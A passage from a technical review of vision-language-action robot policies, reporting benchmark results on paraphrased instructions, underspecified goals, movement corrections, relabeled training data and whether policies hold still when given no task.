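| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 |
| π0.5, only the action expert fine-tuned | 78.6 | 39.1 |

A policy that always performed the same task would score about 10%, so all of these policies recognized many new wordings. Replacing object names with synonyms lowered scores the most. LIBERO-Para attributes 80% to 96% of the failures to paths that diverged from the correct one, which suggests that when the robot failed, it had usually selected the wrong task. The version of π0.5 in the last row should have kept its pretrained language model's knowledge of synonyms, yet it lost 39.5 points.

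Newer models still vary widely in how well they handle paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that models scored between 51% and 82% on the same paraphrases without having trained on them. The models that did best on paraphrases weren't the ones that did best on visual changes.

A policy that ignores its instruction is perfectly robust to paraphrase, so a high robustness score doesn't by itself show that a policy uses its instruction. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how far each policy's success fell when it received another task's instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, paraphrases reduced success only on LIBERO-Goal, where all of their success depended on the instruction. The original OpenVLA's success depended on the instruction in every suite, and a single paraphrase cut its success on LIBERO-Spatial from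 85.6% to 47.6%.

About an hour of further training on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions changed the effect of a paraphrase from a 38-point loss to a 2-point gain. A control policy trained further on the original wordings still lost 32 points. The improvement extended to wordings withheld from training, and the policy relied on its instruction as much as before. This last result matters because pairing many sentences with the same actions could have taught the policy to ignore the words.

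By comparison, rewording at run time helped little. When the policy received three paraphrases and executed the most central of the three predicted actions, it succeeded in 53.2% of trials. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this brittleness to the architecture, but its results suggest that training data is enough to fix it, at least for paraphrases that keep the references to objects intact, as the paper's did. Those paraphrases are an easier test than LIBERO-Para. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 10 points on them on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 33 on LIBERO-Para.

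Training on paraphrases links more sentences to existing behaviors but doesn't add new behaviors. There is little evidence on whether the techniques in earlier sections help with new wordings, because the seven policies tested in LIBERO-Para didn't include LangForce or any policy that uses guidance.

### Goals that have to be worked out

People often leave part of a goal unstated. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks and varied how explicitly the instruction described each one. The policy succeeded in 38.0% of trials when the instruction named every action, object and destination. Success fell by 2.8 points when the instruction identified objects by descriptions that depend on the scene, by 4.5 when it stated the desired outcome instead of the action, and by 15.2 when it stated only an intention, such as wanting the objects sorted by color.

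Some of that last loss is unavoidable, because an intention doesn't always specify what the robot should do. π0.5 still succeeded in 18.8% of trials, half its rate with complete instructions, when the instruction gave an intention but mentioned no object or destination. So a vague instruction was enough in many of these scenes.

RoboSemanticBench's multiple-choice questions require more reasoning, but its main results don't show whether the policies got the answers wrong or failed to act on them. Yu and colleagues also trained a model to write out its reasoning and name a block before acting, which raised average success from 10.7% to 16.0%. In 90% of the arithmetic trials where the robot grasped a block but still failed, the model had written the correct answer but the arm took the wrong block. Most of the remaining problem was therefore in turning the model's answer into action.

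The benchmark changes where the blocks are and which answers they stand for in every episode, so a policy can't succeed by learning a fixed movement for each sentence. Training the model on visual question answering alongside the robot data didn't help either, and success fell to 8.2%.

### Instructions about how to move

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026; a different group from the developers of Action Coherence Guidance) ran the most direct test of policies designed to follow instructions better. They distinguish instructions about what to do, such as putting a carrot on a plate, from instructions about how to do it, such as grasping the carrot by its green end. Their five policies included LangForce, which has vision-only and language-conditioned training branches, and InstructVLA, which is designed to preserve the pretrained model's understanding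 of images and text.

They first collected failed episodes on four simulated tasks. For each failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a video and a timeline of the robot's movements and generated a correction of one or two sentences, such as moving the gripper further right before closing it. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that a robot could carry out all 50. They then reran every failed episode from the same starting state under three conditions:

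- **Retry:** the original instruction with a new random seed.
- **Correction:** the original seed, with the correction added to the instruction.
- **Inverted correction:** the original seed, with the correction's content reversed, such as left for right.

A policy that benefits from the advice should recover more failures with the correction than with either alternative. The retry shows how many failures another attempt would fix by luck. The table gives the percentage of failures recovered, with p-values from tests that compare the outcomes on the same failed episodes:

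| Policy | Failures | Retry | Correction | Inverted | p, correction vs. retry | p, correction vs. inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 36.1 | 17.3 | 11.3 | 0.001 | 0.185 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 0.028 | 0.307 |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 | <0.001 | 0.815 |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.099 | 0.286 |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.549 | 0.219 |

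For InstructVLA and LangForce together, corrections recovered 6.8% of failures, retries 11.2% and inverted corrections 3.4%. Corrections did not differ significantly from retries or inverted corrections in either model. Corrections recovered twice as many failures as inverted ones (20 compared with 10). The reported p-values imply that only the correction worked in 19 cases and only the inverted correction in 9, which gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the two models combined. The content of the corrections may therefore have had a small effect, but there is no sign that corrections were more useful than retries.

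Rerunning the corrections with the retry's seed made little difference, so the new seed doesn't explain why retries did better than corrections. Park and colleagues also tried adding a neutral sentence that asked the robot to follow the task as written. Across all five policies, this recovered 19.7% of failures, compared with 20.9% for retries and 10.2% for corrections. The advice about movement therefore disrupted the policies, rather than the presence of extra text.

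Too little attention to the correction can't be the whole explanation. LangForce's action queries attended about as much to each word of the correction as to each word of the task instruction, yet LangForce didn't clearly benefit.

Instructions added during an episode didn't help either. A vision-language model checked the robot's progress every eight steps. When it added an instruction at every check, success fell from 73.6% to 56.9% for LangForce and from 52.1% to 34.7% for InstructVLA. Some of the generated instructions may have been wrong, but the average drop for these two policies was larger than for the other three.

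### Describing each movement

Park and colleagues suspect the training data. A standard demonstration has one instruction for the whole episode, so the data never pairs the same task with different instructions about how to move. A policy can then reach a low loss by using language only to identify the task.

To test this, they relabeled BridgeData V2 without changing its actions. Existing annotations describe the subtask and the movement at each moment. They cut each episode into segments and used GPT-5.4-mini to turn each segment's annotations into one sentence, such as an instruction to move down over the spoon and close the gripper around it. This produced 272,662 sentences for 43,771 episodes. They appended these sentences to the task instructions and retrained all five policies with LoRA, alongside controls that received only the original instructions.

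The Bridge demonstrations already contain movements in every direction, so new labels that describe those movements can help here without new actions.

The policies learned those words. Park and colleagues compared the robot's path under each correction with its path under the inverted version. The path under the original correction lay further in the specified direction in 84.4% of episodes for the retrained policies and 52.7% for the controls, where chance is about 50%. The median difference between the two paths was 1.74 cm with the new sentences and 0.15 cm without them. LangForce scored 48.0% as released, so its original training had not made it responsive to directions. After relabeling, it scored 77.7%, and InstructVLA rose from 56.0% to 80.2%.

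Task success didn't consistently rise. Without corrections, the relabeled policies succeeded in 52.8% of trials and the controls in 50.9%. Corrections recovered 12.1% of the relabeled policies' failures, about twice the controls' rate, but plain retries recovered 14.4%. Only InternVLA-M1 recovered more failures with corrections (21.0%) than with retries (16.5%), and that difference could easily be due to chance. Moving in the right direction is evidently not enough to rescue most failed attempts.

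The retraining also lowered LangForce's ordinary success, from 73.6% as released to 53.5% for the control and 50.3% with the new sentences. Most of this loss came from the retraining procedure, since the control's success fell by almost as much.

Because robots can often complete these tasks without the advice, Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark in which only the instruction reveals how the robot must act. In one task, it has to grasp a carrot by the named end. In another, it has to put a spoon on the named half of a towel. These are the percentages of successful episodes in which the robot also followed that part of the instruction:

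| Policies | Grasp the named end | Place on the named half |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 54.5 | 52.5 |
| Controls | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| Relabeled | 35.3 | 44.4 |

A policy that ignored the instruction would score 50%, so relabeling brought no improvement. The remaining task asks the robot to approach a carrot from a named side because an invisible barrier blocks the other. This task is a harder test because it also rules out the robot's usual route. In every success, the gripper passed over the barrier.

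Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the content of the new sentences. About 84% mention a direction of motion, but few mention which side to approach from, which part of an object to grasp or where on a surface to place it. The retrained policies can combine a familiar task with a familiar direction, which they couldn't do if each instruction were only a label for a whole task. But "left" may itself work as a label for a small trained movement, and phrases with no matching movement in the training data had no reliable effect. These experiments used one simulated robot and short tasks, so a broader set of descriptions might do better.

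### When there is no task to carry out

A policy that uses its goal only to select a trained behavior cannot respond to a goal by holding still. Jang and colleagues tested six policies on LIBERO-Goal with an empty instruction. They counted a robot as holding still if it completed no task, touched nothing and moved its arm less than 5 cm. None of the policies held still in any of 200 episodes.

π0.5 completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 94.0% of these episodes, although it was the task paired with the starting state in only 9.0%. Four of the other policies completed a task in 30.5% to 63.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed one but always moved.

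The two versions of GR00T N1.7 that had followed goal swaps well also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither version ever held still. One completed a trained task in 61.0% of episodes and the other in 73.0%. A policy would behave this way if k(g) assigned every sentence to a trained behavior.

Beginning the instruction with "if no task is given do not move" didn't stop any of the six policies from moving, and three of them completed unrequested tasks more often than before. Putting the same sentence before SmolVLA's normal instructions reduced its success on them from 75.5% to 1.0%.

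When the command was "do something", Zhan and colleagues' steering method increased unrequested action even more for π0 than for π0.5. It raised π0's average success on the scenes' usual tasks from 26.3% to 62.5%. On LIBERO-Goal, success rose only from 2.2% to 5.4%, but that figure doesn't count any other task the robot may have completed.

Jang and colleagues tried two remedies that resemble techniques from earlier sections. One decides whether the robot should start by comparing the policy's predictions with and without the instruction, as classifier-free guidance does. If the difference is no larger than the policy's ordinary random variation, the arm stays still. Given empty, vague and nonsense instructions, five of the six policies stayed still in at least 96% of episodes with this check. The check worked badly for π0.5, where it allowed movement on some nonsense instructions and blocked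 22% of normal ones.

The other remedy is similar to goal dropout but uses a different target action. In 15% of the training examples, the researchers replaced the instruction with an empty, neutral or random string and trained GR00T N1.7 to hold still. Over three training runs, the resulting policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes with such inputs, and their success on normal instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. The arm still drifted, and how far depended on the training seed. With one seed, it stayed within 5 cm in at least 87.5% of episodes for every type of input, but with another it did so in as few as 1.0%. These episodes began with the arm at rest, so they don't show whether the policy would stop in the middle of a reach, as *DeRail* required.

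The training had no effect on how the policies responded to instructions that looked like tasks but named an absent object. The retrained policies never held still for these instructions and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% for a control. Jang and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned to recognize what a non-task input looks like, but not to check whether the scene allows the task. The training examples never required them to compare the named object with the objects on the table. Training them to hold still when the named object is absent would test whether they can learn to make this comparison.
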